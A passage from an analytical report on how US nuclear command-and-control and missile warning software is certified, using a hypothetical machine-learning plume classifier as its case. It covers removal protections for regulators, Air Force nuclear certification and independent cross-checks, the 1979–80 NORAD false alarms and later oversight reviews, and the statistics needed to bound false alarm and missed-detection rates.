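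The ruling does not directly decide whether NRC commissioners keep their job protections. They have probably lost them, because they issue binding rules and enforce them against private companies, which the majority regarded as executive power. It is less clear whether lower officials are still protected, which matters because a branch chief, not the commissioners, signed the Limerick amendments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may also affect civil servants' job protections.

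Supporters of these changes want regulators to answer to someone voters can remove, and they think the NRC has been too slow and cautious. In the May order Trump complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, although high construction costs and weak demand for electricity surely explain much of that. The public will blame a regulator for an accident but seldom for failing to get a reactor built, so a regulator that answers to nobody may ignore the harm that delay causes.

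Opponents answer that a regulator must sometimes refuse what a president wants, and that officials who expect to lose their jobs for refusing may comply instead. Fixed deadlines add to the pressure. The dissenting justices also objected on legal grounds, finding no clause about removal in the Constitution and criticising the majority for exempting the Federal Reserve while leaving the status of other officials uncertain.

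Limerick provides a little evidence on whether the pressure has changed technical decisions. The staff rejected Constellation's justification in July 2025, two months after the order on the NRC and about five weeks after Hanson's dismissal. They approved the design six months later despite some gaps in the testing, but the published evaluation gives technical reasons and shows no sign of political interference. This is a mild test, because the dispute concerned one module at a plant already in operation. A refusal that stopped a project the White House cared about would be a harder test.

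The 1974 law combined legal independence with protection from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, Congress can still make an NC3 certification board legally independent of the Department of Defense, but it probably cannot stop the president from dismissing the members. A board that ruled only on the Pentagon's own software might argue that it exercises no power over private parties, but that argument seems weak because the president is also commander in chief. Congress may have more freedom to protect a body that only investigates and reports, but such a body would review software without certifying it.

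Congress could still make it harder for a president to obtain a favourable verdict by dismissing board members. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation. Suppose the law required four of a board's five Senate-confirmed members to approve new warning software before it could be used. A president could dismiss two who refused, but the remaining three could not approve the software until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. The same rule could delay an urgent repair if the board had vacancies, so Congress would also have to decide what software the watch floor may run in the meantime.

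## Who approves nuclear command and control software today

Air Force nuclear certification is the most demanding publicly documented approval process for American military nuclear software. The published rules suggest that the hypothetical plume classifier would never go through it, even though the Space Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force and follows the same instructions. The organisations that run missile warning would instead decide whether to approve the classifier, under rules that are mostly secret.

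### Air Force nuclear certification

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, revised March 2026), the process starts with the programme manager, who is responsible for buying and maintaining a system. The manager and the command that will use the system decide whether a new item or a change may need nuclear certification. If so, the manager sends a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement to a team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. The statement describes the change and its likely effects on safety, manuals, training, and the compatibility of the weapon with its equipment. The team sends it to the offices responsible for each of these areas. If those offices see no effect, the team tells the manager and the process normally ends. The certifiers therefore depend on the manager to report a change and describe it properly, much as the FAA depended on Boeing to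 describe MCAS.

If the change does need certification, the Nuclear Weapons Center lists the required tasks, the manager turns the list into a detailed plan, and the Center approves it. Several offices then make separate decisions. The Nuclear Weapons Center decides whether the item is physically and electrically compatible with the weapon. The Air Force Safety Center decides whether the design meets the nuclear safety criteria, and software gets its closest scrutiny in this review. For a new weapon system or a major change, a group of specialists drafts safety rules for operating it. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, the Pentagon's chief buyer, must approve those rules before anyone uses the system with real weapons. Another office approves the technical manuals. Finally, the command that will operate the system certifies the first unit after training and usually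 an inspection.

When every task in the plan is complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a summary letter and the item's entry on the Master Nuclear Certification List changes to "Nuclear". An item that has passed only the design stages is listed as "Design", and units may not use it in nuclear operations.

The Safety Center is a full certifier, because if the plan calls for its approval, the item can't be certified without a letter from the Center. It reports to the Air Force's chief of safety, while the Nuclear Weapons Center belongs to Air Force Materiel Command, which also manages most of the service's purchasing. Exceptions to the criteria are possible. If software doesn't meet one, the programme manager assesses the risk and proposes ways to reduce it, and a senior official may formally accept the remaining risk. The FAA and the NRC also grant exceptions, but there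 the official who accepts the risk doesn't work for the organisation that wants the equipment.

The public can download the instruction, but only someone with a military access card and a government network connection can open the certification list, which shows the results. Even the NATO countries that host American nuclear weapons get only an extract, as a spreadsheet.

### What the NSA and the Department of Energy certify

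The Air Force lets other agencies certify some of the software they make. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the keys, codes and algorithms it produces for its own equipment. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing and building the warheads, certifies the software in the equipment it supplies. The Air Force accepts both certifications without repeating the work, as long as the software runs under the conditions in which the agency qualified it, including the same type of processor, operating system and compiler.

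Unlike the NSA, the Department of Energy is not part of the Department of Defense. Through its National Nuclear Security Administration and Sandia National Laboratories, it also helps decide whether an aircraft and a nuclear bomb are compatible. An outside department therefore already helps approve some military nuclear equipment and has access to the relevant secrets. But it has this role because it made the weapon, and when it qualifies its own software, it too is certifying itself.

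### The independent cross-check

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) describes how the service checks software before the Safety Center rules on it. The manual focuses on critical signals, which are the actions and messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use, such as commands to arm or launch it, as well as the command that makes it safe again. Software that can start, alter or validate such a signal must normally undergo a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

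The team that carries out the NSCCA must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The team and the developer can't belong to the same company. If both are in government, they can't share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. The developer may not hire a former team member to work on the same software for at least three years. Team members sign nondisclosure agreements so that the developer doesn't learn how they test. These rules are much stricter than DO-178C, which lets a colleague of the programmer do the checking. They would also have ruled out the arrangement at Limerick, where Westinghouse employees verified Westinghouse's design.

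The team devises its own tests from the safety requirements. It reads the source code and runs the software on production hardware or an equivalent simulation, using data that represent real operations. It first checks that the software performs its nuclear functions correctly, then looks for anything else the software could do that might endanger a weapon. In an NSCCA, unlike in the civil processes, the team assumes that someone may have planted a fault deliberately, so it obtains compilers and other tools from their original suppliers instead of relying on the developer's copies. At the end it should compile the source code itself and compare the result with the delivered program bit by bit, which would expose a last-minute substitution.

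The team sends its report directly to the Safety Center, which decides whether a fault affects safety. The team reports ordinary faults to the programme office, but must report any sign of sabotage straight to the Safety Center. The team can't refuse the software, so its review isn't a certification, although the Safety Center would find a bad report hard to ignore.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the programme office chooses the team, subject to the Safety Center's approval. The manual requires the team to be financially independent of the developer but not of the programme office, which also wants the software finished. A team that hopes for more work could have some reason to avoid being difficult.

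Less critical software gets a lighter check, called a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation. It requires the same separation from the developer, but the team may reuse the developer's test procedures and does not look for sabotage. For updates that should not affect critical signals, the developer may simply repeat its own tests. The Safety Center decides which type of check applies.

### Whether missile warning needs nuclear certification

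The U.S. Air Force manual applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. The word "monitor" does not appear to cover missile warning. The manual refers readers to its chapter on critical signals for the meaning of these terms, and that chapter lists nothing that resembles detecting a foreign missile.

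The chapter also explains why it leaves out warning. It traces every critical signal from "human intent", meaning the action of an authorised person, forward to the weapon. A warning comes before that action, because it helps the person decide what to do. The manual similarly exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety certification. The software may prepare the coordinates of a nuclear target, but it is exempt because a person then enters them into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, the plume classifier would be exempt, since the president's decision comes between its output and any weapon.

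Another instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), covers the radios, terminals, messaging and conferencing equipment that carry a president's orders. The Air Force manages this equipment as a single weapon system, and the NC3 directorate of the Nuclear Weapons Center certifies its "mission worthiness". That directorate also maintains and modernises the equipment, so it is largely certifying its own work. The instruction excludes some systems from this weapon system, such as early warning radar.

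Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) implements both the certification instruction and the software manual. American rules thus require nuclear certification for software that launches a missile, but apparently not for software that reports an incoming one.

This makes sense if the aim is to stop a weapon from going off without a valid order. The manual focuses so heavily on that danger that it classes a launch command that fails to get through as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. But a false warning could lead a president to give a valid order for a mistaken reason, and every critical signal and all of the certified software would then work as intended.

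### How warning systems gain acceptance

The most informative public document on how warning systems are approved is a September 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the command released in redacted form in 2018. The director of the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, describes it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). (Hays, cited earlier, is a different author.) According to the instruction, J65, a STRATCOM staff office, certifies data from SBIRS and the Defense Support Program satellites.

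The office certifies the data for both Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, the system that warns national leaders of a strategic attack, and the Theater Event System, which warns American forces and allies of shorter-range missiles. Shorter-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning, whereas the instruction requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". The same satellites and ground station serve both systems, so a plume classifier in the shared software would presumably need a separate certification decision for each use, and a setting that suited one might be unacceptable for the other.

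STRATCOM has used this power to certify HEO-2, the second SBIRS sensor to reach orbit, and its supporting ground systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, announced the decision and said it meant that HEO-2 had demonstrated "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". In its fiscal 2021 budget request, the U.S. Air Force still described the warning system at Cheyenne Mountain as combining information "from certified sources". STRATCOM's certification may be the one Hays meant when he wrote that SBIRS had been through a formal process for NC3.

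Later changes also need approval. Hayes reports that in 2011 a missile warning office at U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) kept "strict control" of the system's design and procedures through review boards and configuration control boards, which rule on proposed changes. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which validates warnings of an attack on the United States or Canada, has its own instruction on controlling changes and tests, which a local U.S. Air Force instruction for warning units cites. NORAD is a joint American and Canadian command, and its Canadian deputy commander attended a 2015 STRATCOM meeting to assess the warning mission. Canada therefore has some part in running the system, but it isn't clear whether it could block a change to American satellite software.

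Warning systems must also meet technical standards for NC3. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) assessed the ground radars against criteria that included a presidential directive and a secret instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the technical performance of nuclear command and control. The department thus treats missile warning as part of NC3 when it sets performance standards, even though missile warning seems to fall outside Air Force nuclear certification.

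NC3 systems need separate approval for cybersecurity. Under the 2019 U.S. Air Force instruction, the commander of STRATCOM delegates the power to authorise particular NC3 systems to officials in other commands, including Air Force Space Command (now the Space Force). These officials can refuse to let a system operate if its security is too weak. Their decision covers protection from intruders, so approval would not show whether the classifier can distinguish a missile from a fire.

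The last step is operational acceptance by the unit that will use the system. For example, the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted FORGE in 2025. The Space Force had announced the acceptance of a new mobile ground system for SBIRS that April.

If these rules still apply, the plume classifier would go through roughly these steps. The programme manager would propose it under Gurpartap Sandhoo, who, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, directs the Space Development Agency and has overseen all Space Force purchases of missile warning and tracking systems since May 2026. The developer and military testers would test the software, possibly with oversight from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who can report on the results but not reject the system. A configuration control board would rule on the change to the warning system, and a cybersecurity official would authorise it. STRATCOM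 would certify the resulting data for strategic warning, and a squadron would accept the software for use.

### What the public record leaves unclear

Much of that route is inferred from old documents. Hayes acknowledges that the 2011 instruction may no longer be in force. The United States has since created the Space Force and re-established US Space Command, a separate military command for operations in space. According to the U.S. Space Force (2022), its warning units were sending their data to Space Command's missile warning centres by December 2022. J65's power to certify may have moved to Space Command, or STRATCOM may have kept it as part of its responsibility for NC3 as a whole.

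It is also uncertain when the certification applies. The 2011 instruction concerns data from a satellite system, and HEO-2 was a new sensor, but a plume classifier would be a change to ground software that already handles certified data. STRATCOM might certify the data again, or a configuration control board might approve the classifier as an ordinary update. The public accounts of FORGE's acceptance also do not show whether STRATCOM certified the software separately before the squadron began to rely on it.

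The biggest gap in the public documents on missile warning is that they describe no equivalent of the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), in which a separate team runs its own tests and searches for sabotage. The classified instructions may contain one. Someone with clearance could quickly find out by asking who last examined the infrared processing code, who chose that team, and whether it had to use the developer's data. Without clearance, the safest conclusion is that warning software needs approval from someone other than its developer, but outsiders can't tell how thoroughly that person's staff examine it.

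### The Oversight Council and the assessments Congress requires

Congress created the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2014. Its co-chairs are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, and its members include the commander of STRATCOM and the director of the NSA. The Council oversees NC3 across the Defense Department, and the services can bring it problems that they can't solve alone. Together, its members have the authority to stop almost any programme, but the law doesn't require the Council to approve software before it enters service.

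Under 10 U.S.C. 171a, the Council must decide each year whether the missile warning and attack assessment system has met military requirements for availability, survivability and endurance. If it has not, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must explain why to the congressional defence committees. The statute does not list accuracy among these requirements, so a classifier that often mistook sun glint for missiles could run without interruption and satisfy all three.

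The other provision limits changes that would give national leaders less warning of a strategic missile attack. The department may not spend money on such a change until a year after it notifies the committees. This would give Congress time to object to a classifier that held back detections for longer analysis. It would not help if the department expected a classifier to save time but the classifier discarded real launches in practice, because nobody would know that a notice was due.

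Two other laws require regular assessments. Under 10 U.S.C. 492, the commander of STRATCOM and the Air Force and Navy officers in charge of nuclear forces must assess, every two years, the systems they are responsible for, including nuclear command and control. They consider safety, reliability and performance, among other things. Congress receives their reports unaltered, so the secretary can't soften an unwelcome finding, but the officers are still assessing their own systems. Under 10 U.S.C. 499, STRATCOM and US Cyber Command must jointly assess at least once a year whether nuclear command and control could keep working through a cyberattack. Cyber Command's view is partly separate because it doesn't run the warning system.

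STRATCOM and the Joint Staff also run their own programmes to evaluate how well NC3 performs. All of these assessments can reveal problems and prompt repairs, but none is a certification, because a poor result does not in itself keep software out of service.

### How far the department certifies itself

Of the bodies in the table, STRATCOM, NORAD, the Space Force squadron and the cybersecurity official deal with missile warning systems, and the Oversight Council oversees all of NC3. The other bodies, in the roles listed, deal mainly with nuclear weapons and the equipment that controls them, so they would probably have no say over the plume classifier.

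| Body | Reports to | What it decides | Can it refuse? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATCOM | Secretary of Defense | Whether satellite data are fit for attack warning, under the 2011 instruction | Yes, if the instruction still applies | Redacted 2011 instruction; occasional announcements |
| NORAD | US and Canadian governments | Control of changes and tests in the warning system | Unclear | The existence of its instruction |
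| Space Force warning squadron | Space Force | Operational acceptance | Presumably | Announcements |
| Cybersecurity authorising official | Own command, with power delegated by STRATCOM | Whether a system is secure enough to operate | Yes | General procedure |
| Oversight Council | Secretary of Defense | NC3 priorities; yearly finding on the warning system | No formal power over individual software | The law; little about its findings |
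| Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Air Force Materiel Command | Compatibility with the weapon; final nuclear certification | Yes | Procedure, but not the list of certified items |
| Air Force Safety Center | Air Force chief of safety | Whether a design meets nuclear safety criteria | Yes | Criteria, but not decisions |
| NSCCA team | Safety Center, for its findings | Nothing; it tests and reports | No | Rules for its work |
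| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Secretary of Defense | Safety rules for each nuclear weapon system | Yes | Procedure |
| NSA | Secretary of Defense | Its own cryptographic software | Yes | Division of responsibility |
| Department of Energy | President | Software in equipment it supplies; part of weapon compatibility | Yes | Division of responsibility |

For missile warning, the Department of Defense certifies its own software. Every body that could clearly refuse the plume classifier belongs to the department. NORAD is a partial exception because it also answers to Canada, but its power over software is uncertain. If the Secretary of Defense wanted the classifier in service, no official outside the department could block it. Congress could withhold money or pass a law, but it doesn't rule on whether a particular program works.

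It would not be quite fair to say that developers approve their own work, because STRATCOM doesn't buy the satellites or write the software. Its commander would have to advise a president on the strength of a warning, perhaps within minutes, and so has good reason to reject a system that might be wrong. That gives STRATCOM managerial independence from the programme office. But STRATCOM also has reasons to approve new systems. It is answerable for modernising NC3, and its commander has publicly favoured bringing machine learning into the nuclear systems. A delay may also leave the command with ageing equipment that it trusts even less.

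Legally, the department still certifies its own weapon-control software, but the internal checkers are much more independent. The Safety Center can refuse a design, and the NSCCA team has stronger protection from the developer than the FAA or the NRC requires for people who check civil software. The department evidently knows how to organise independent checks of secret software, since it has done so where a fault might set off a weapon. It could apply the same rules to the plume classifier without a new law, but it would first need to change the manual, under which verifiers are expected to read and audit all source code. That would reveal little about a learned component.

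## What outside reviews of missile warning and nuclear command systems have found

Congress and the Defense Department have let outsiders examine missile warning and nuclear command systems several times, usually after something went wrong. The fullest public record covers false alarms in 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, whose computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado analysed data from the satellites and radars. NORAD sent the results to other command posts, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

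### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at all three places showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten American fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, links this alarm to a story that the future defense secretary Robert Gates heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In that story, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say other warning systems had detected no launches.

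NORAD had been testing software on its operational warning computers, and a simulated attack from the test reached the live displays. NORAD never established exactly what happened, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. It could not reproduce the failure, and its commander wrote in March 1980 that he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

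The next alarms led to a Senate inquiry by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and more 18 seconds later. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show an attack too. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off.

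Officers at the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip apparently changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, but the false reports also reached SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

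There is some doubt about whether the chip caused the false attack report. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The design flaw is clearer. The message format allowed a small hardware fault to turn a routine line check into an attack report.

### What the inquiries established

Hart visited the command centres at NORAD and the Pentagon, while Senate staff went to SAC and interviewed officials. The House Committee on Government Operations also asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), for a review. For GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the auditors worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, using NORAD's documents and GAO's earlier reviews. Neither inquiry describes its staff testing the software. Both relied on explanations from the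 government and industry specialists who did the technical work for NORAD.

Teledyne Brown Engineering, a specialist contractor, reported that NORAD's test plans generally followed the software's requirements well. This gave little protection where the requirements were incomplete. GAO attributed the June alarms partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Until those alarms, NORAD's command post had no display of what its computers were sending to other command posts.

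The Senate inquiry also published figures that are hard to find for any later period. In 1979 officers held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and 1,544 routine ones. In the first half of 1980 they held 69 and 2,159, respectively. NORAD estimated that faulty computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. It had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980, so nobody could calculate a reliable false alarm rate for equipment faults.

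Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, since people had caught the computers' errors. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements may be right, because starting bomber engines is far short of launching an attack, but Soviet commanders who noticed could have put their own forces on alert. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

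The senators were less confident that officers would recognise a real attack if it followed a burst of false data. In June 1980, officers could check the warnings against data that the satellites and one type of radar sent directly to all four main command posts, bypassing NORAD's faulty equipment. The hypothetical plume classifier would work inside the satellite processing, so its errors could appear in that satellite data.

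Both inquiries criticised the way the Air Force managed missile warning. Four of its major commands shared responsibility for the system, although the senators found no evidence that this had caused the June alarms. GAO counted eight contractors working for four contracting offices, only one of which was at NORAD. It partly blamed this arrangement for a five-year delay in NORAD's new computer system. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also made NORAD use standard military computers that weren't designed for continuous real-time work. The computers had too little capacity, and NORAD postponed 49 warning requirements.

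The inquiries disagreed about federal purchasing rules. The senators wanted to exempt missile warning computers from rules that also applied to payroll machines, but GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. GAO had the better evidence on the delays, because buying the computers took about the normal time and the overrun came later, during software development and testing.

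### What changed afterwards

NORAD dealt with the specific faults quickly. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original data, and a display of what it was sending. It also stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A separate $16 million test facility began operating in September 1980. It moved tests off the live computers, which guarded against a repeat of the November alarm even though nobody knew exactly how that failure had happened.

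In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs released NORAD from the requirement to use the standard computers, as GAO had recommended, but NORAD was still using them four years later. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testified as head of GAO that false events "have not stopped". NORAD and the other main command centres still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences by 1985. The department had promised replacement computers by 1987, but in 1985 it expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

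In 1991 GAO found that modernising NORAD's computers would cost at least $360 million more than Congress had been told. The Air Force was also postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule, which left more work for the final stages.

GAO can recommend changes but can't order the department to make them. Congressional committees have had trouble even getting information. In 1982 the House committee recommended that the department report quarterly on the computer replacement. The department called this "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no evidence that it ever sent the reports.

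Congress has more leverage when it withholds money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 limited some of the Air Force's funds until it reported on how it would acquire an airborne command post.

### Recent reviews of programmes and management

An outside commission examined the safeguards against accidental and unauthorised nuclear use from 1990 to 1992, but GAO's recent public reports on NC3 deal mostly with cost, schedules and management. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2015) covered seven programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Defense Department had delayed important satellite terminals for bombers by several years, and that GAO made no recommendations.

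GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) examined six of the Air Force's most expensive NC3 programmes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force understood its systems' short-term needs better than before but had lacked the resources to study their long-term needs. Four programmes had compressed schedules. Two planned to enter development without an engineering review meant to establish that their requirements were feasible and affordable. Skipping that review could affect certification later, because testers judge finished software against those requirements.

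The 2015 and 2017 reviews covered radios, terminals, conferencing equipment and mission planning, but not missile warning software, so they provide little evidence about whether a warning would be correct.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* then examined how the Defense Department was following up on earlier reviews of its nuclear forces. GAO found that 96 of 247 detailed recommendations from 2014 were still open. It also found that the department's main nuclear oversight groups lacked clearly defined roles and ways of working together. The department replaced one group in 2021, and GAO closed a related recommendation because it expected no further action.

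The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the missile warning system's ground radars in 2016. The inspector general is part of the Defense Department but not of the commands that run the radars. Inspectors visited five of the six sites and found that no single Air Force person or organisation was responsible for funding, modernising and sustaining the radars. Senators had made much the same complaint in 1980.

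Some spare parts also failed to meet the original specifications, and crews repaired or altered parts to keep the radars running. The inspector general accepted the Air Force's response to a recommendation that it count essential supporting equipment as part of the radar system. The evaluation covered the physical condition of the sites, not whether their software identified missiles correctly.

### Reviews of nuclear certification

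Two other reviews examined the certification process itself. In 2017 the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, studied nuclear certification for new systems. It urged the service to move from pass-fail decisions on each criterion toward quantified risk. Engineers would estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and an official would decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

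Quantified risk estimates would suit a learned component better than pass/fail criteria, because such software always makes some errors. But estimates for very rare failures depend heavily on assumptions, and a programme manager under pressure may find it easier to argue for a lower estimate than to dismiss a failed criterion.

The Air Force had reason to reconsider its process because the last comparable system it had certified was the B-2 bomber, in the early 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Certifying the Nuclear Fleet in a Cyber World*. By 2018 the service had a plan for certifying the next ones. Its current rules suggest that it has adopted the board's advice only partly, if at all. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction revised in March 2026, an item is still either certified or not, although an official may accept the risk when software misses a criterion.

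The National Strategic Research Institute at the University of Nebraska compared the Air Force and Navy certification processes in a review completed in 2020. Its team examined the rules, looked for ways to streamline them and proposed a redesign to senior STRATCOM leaders. The institute called the review independent, and the team probably was independent of the people who write the software, but STRATCOM sponsors the institute. The institute's public account doesn't include detailed findings or any mention of changes that followed.

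### How STRATCOM scores command and control

The Nautilus Institute had to use a freedom of information request to obtain SI 526-01, a STRATCOM instruction from June 2020 on testing nuclear weapon systems. It received a redacted copy in November 2020. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes much of the text and adds Hayes's own conclusions.

The instruction requires the military services to estimate the reliability of "command and control procedures", meaning the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a nuclear weapon within the time allowed. The measurement starts when someone transmits the order and ends when the weapon is released. Where feasible, flight tests should begin with a practice order, so that they test the communications and the crew as well as the missile.

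STRATCOM also grades some radio links, including the one between the missile silos and the aircraft that can launch their missiles if an attack destroys the underground control centres. The grade for that link is based on how often it works in exercises called Giant Ball over 12 months. A score of 99 percent is green and anything below 96 percent is red, with other grades in between. The instruction has a separate table for two-way voice links.

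The text says that the services must report command and control reliability to reveal problems and trends, but that it does not enter the calculation of weapon system reliability. It is also missing from STRATCOM's formula for the probability that a weapon arrives at its target:

*Probability of arrival = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)*

PLS is the probability that the weapon survives until launch, WSR is its reliability, and PTP is the probability that it gets through enemy defences. PCLIP appears to be the probability that it hits terrain on the way. The formula assumes that the crew has received a valid order and acted on it.

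Hayes infers from this that the overall probability of positive control, meaning that an authorised order leads to the use of a weapon, is unknown. In his example, which uses invented figures, a missile is 90 percent reliable and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, so the combined probability is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent.

Despite the omission from the formula, STRATCOM might calculate the overall figure elsewhere, in classified work. Hayes has firmer grounds for doubting that the figures would combine well, because each service chooses its own method, subject to STRATCOM's approval, and the released text gives no rule for lowering the command and control estimate when a radio link gets a poor grade.

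Using peacetime scores to predict performance in a nuclear war is also a problem. Hayes cites Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that connections would come and go too unpredictably during an attack for a single probability to mean much. In 2019 General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. But he added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." Hayes also suggests that reassuring figures may make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, but he offers no direct evidence.

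His criticism about AI is also an inference from what the instruction leaves out. He finds that it includes no measures of an AI system's detection accuracy, its false positives and negatives, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, or the time people need to work with it. He acknowledges that STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since 2020.

Even with those measures, SI 526-01 would not cover the plume classifier, because the instruction, like the Air Force's software manual, starts from a person's order rather than the warning that prompted it.

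### What the public cannot see

Hart and Goldwater wrote classified and unclassified versions of their report, and Bowsher saved the details of GAO's 1985 assessment for a closed session. Defense News (2017) noted that GAO's 2017 report was also the public version of a classified one. Members of Congress may therefore know much more about these weaknesses than the public. Even so, the public versions of the early reports explained what had failed and how NORAD had fixed it. They omitted a smaller false alarm on 28 May 1980, which became public only when the National Security Archive published documents in 2012.

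Recent releases reveal less. STRATCOM removed the required numbers of tests and levels of statistical confidence from the released copy of SI 526-01. It also withheld some unclassified passages because, read together, they might reveal classified facts. The Department of Defense Inspector General's radar evaluation became public in 2018, about 17 months after a private researcher requested it. The inspector general blacked out the headline of the first finding and the figures for how often each radar was available and how long it ran between failures. An outsider can learn that the radars had trouble with spare parts, but not whether they were reliable enough.

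In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which examined whether the department could still command its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public entry lists the report's title and number and indicates that no redacted version is available.

On 12 January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*. The auditors are to assess how effectively the department has reduced cybersecurity risks in high-risk NC3 systems. The office didn't name the systems in its announcement, and no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

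## What a certifier of AI missile warning would have to establish

None of the published reviews gives a current false alarm rate or missed-detection rate for American missile warning. A certifier of the hypothetical plume classifier would need both rates, because a classifier could bring either one to zero by labeling nothing or everything as a plume.

The certifier would first have to define a failure. NORAD had one false alarm in 1979 if only the simulated attack on its screens counts, but as many as 78 if every threat conference that year counts. In this section, a false alarm is a mistaken report that reaches the command centres, and a missed detection is a real launch that the classifier discards.

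### How much error-free operation is enough

If false alarms occur at random, at a steady average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3, so a certifier who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r* needs about 3/*r* years of operation without a false alarm. This is 30 years for a limit of one false alarm per ten years, and 3,000 years for a limit of one per thousand years. A single false alarm would lengthen the 30 years to about 47.

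For missed detections, the number of launches tested matters more than the length of the test. If the classifier misses a share *p* of launches, and each launch is an independent trial, the chance that it detects *n* launches in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the classifier must detect 2,995 launches in a row. If it misses one, the required total rises to about 4,740 launches.

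The world may produce that many launches in about two years. Russia's defence ministry, quoted by the news site www1.ru (2025), said its forces had detected more than 1,300 launches of missiles and space rockets in 2025 by early October. But many of these were probably short-range missiles or routine satellite launches, and few would resemble a salvo of intercontinental missiles. Repeated launches of one rocket from one site are also hardly independent trials.

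*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for tests of AI models: the sample must be large enough, the test must resemble real use, and success must carry over to cases outside the test. The 2,995 launches could satisfy the first condition and fail the other two.

False alarms set a harder standard for each judgement. According to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, the Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014. If the classifier judged 8,000 harmless events a year and any mistake could cause a false alarm, limiting false alarms to one every ten years would allow at most one mistake in 80,000 judgements. Limiting them to one every thousand years would allow at most one in 8 million. Later checks by radar and officers would relax these limits only to the extent that they catch the classifier's mistakes.

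### What an alarm would mean

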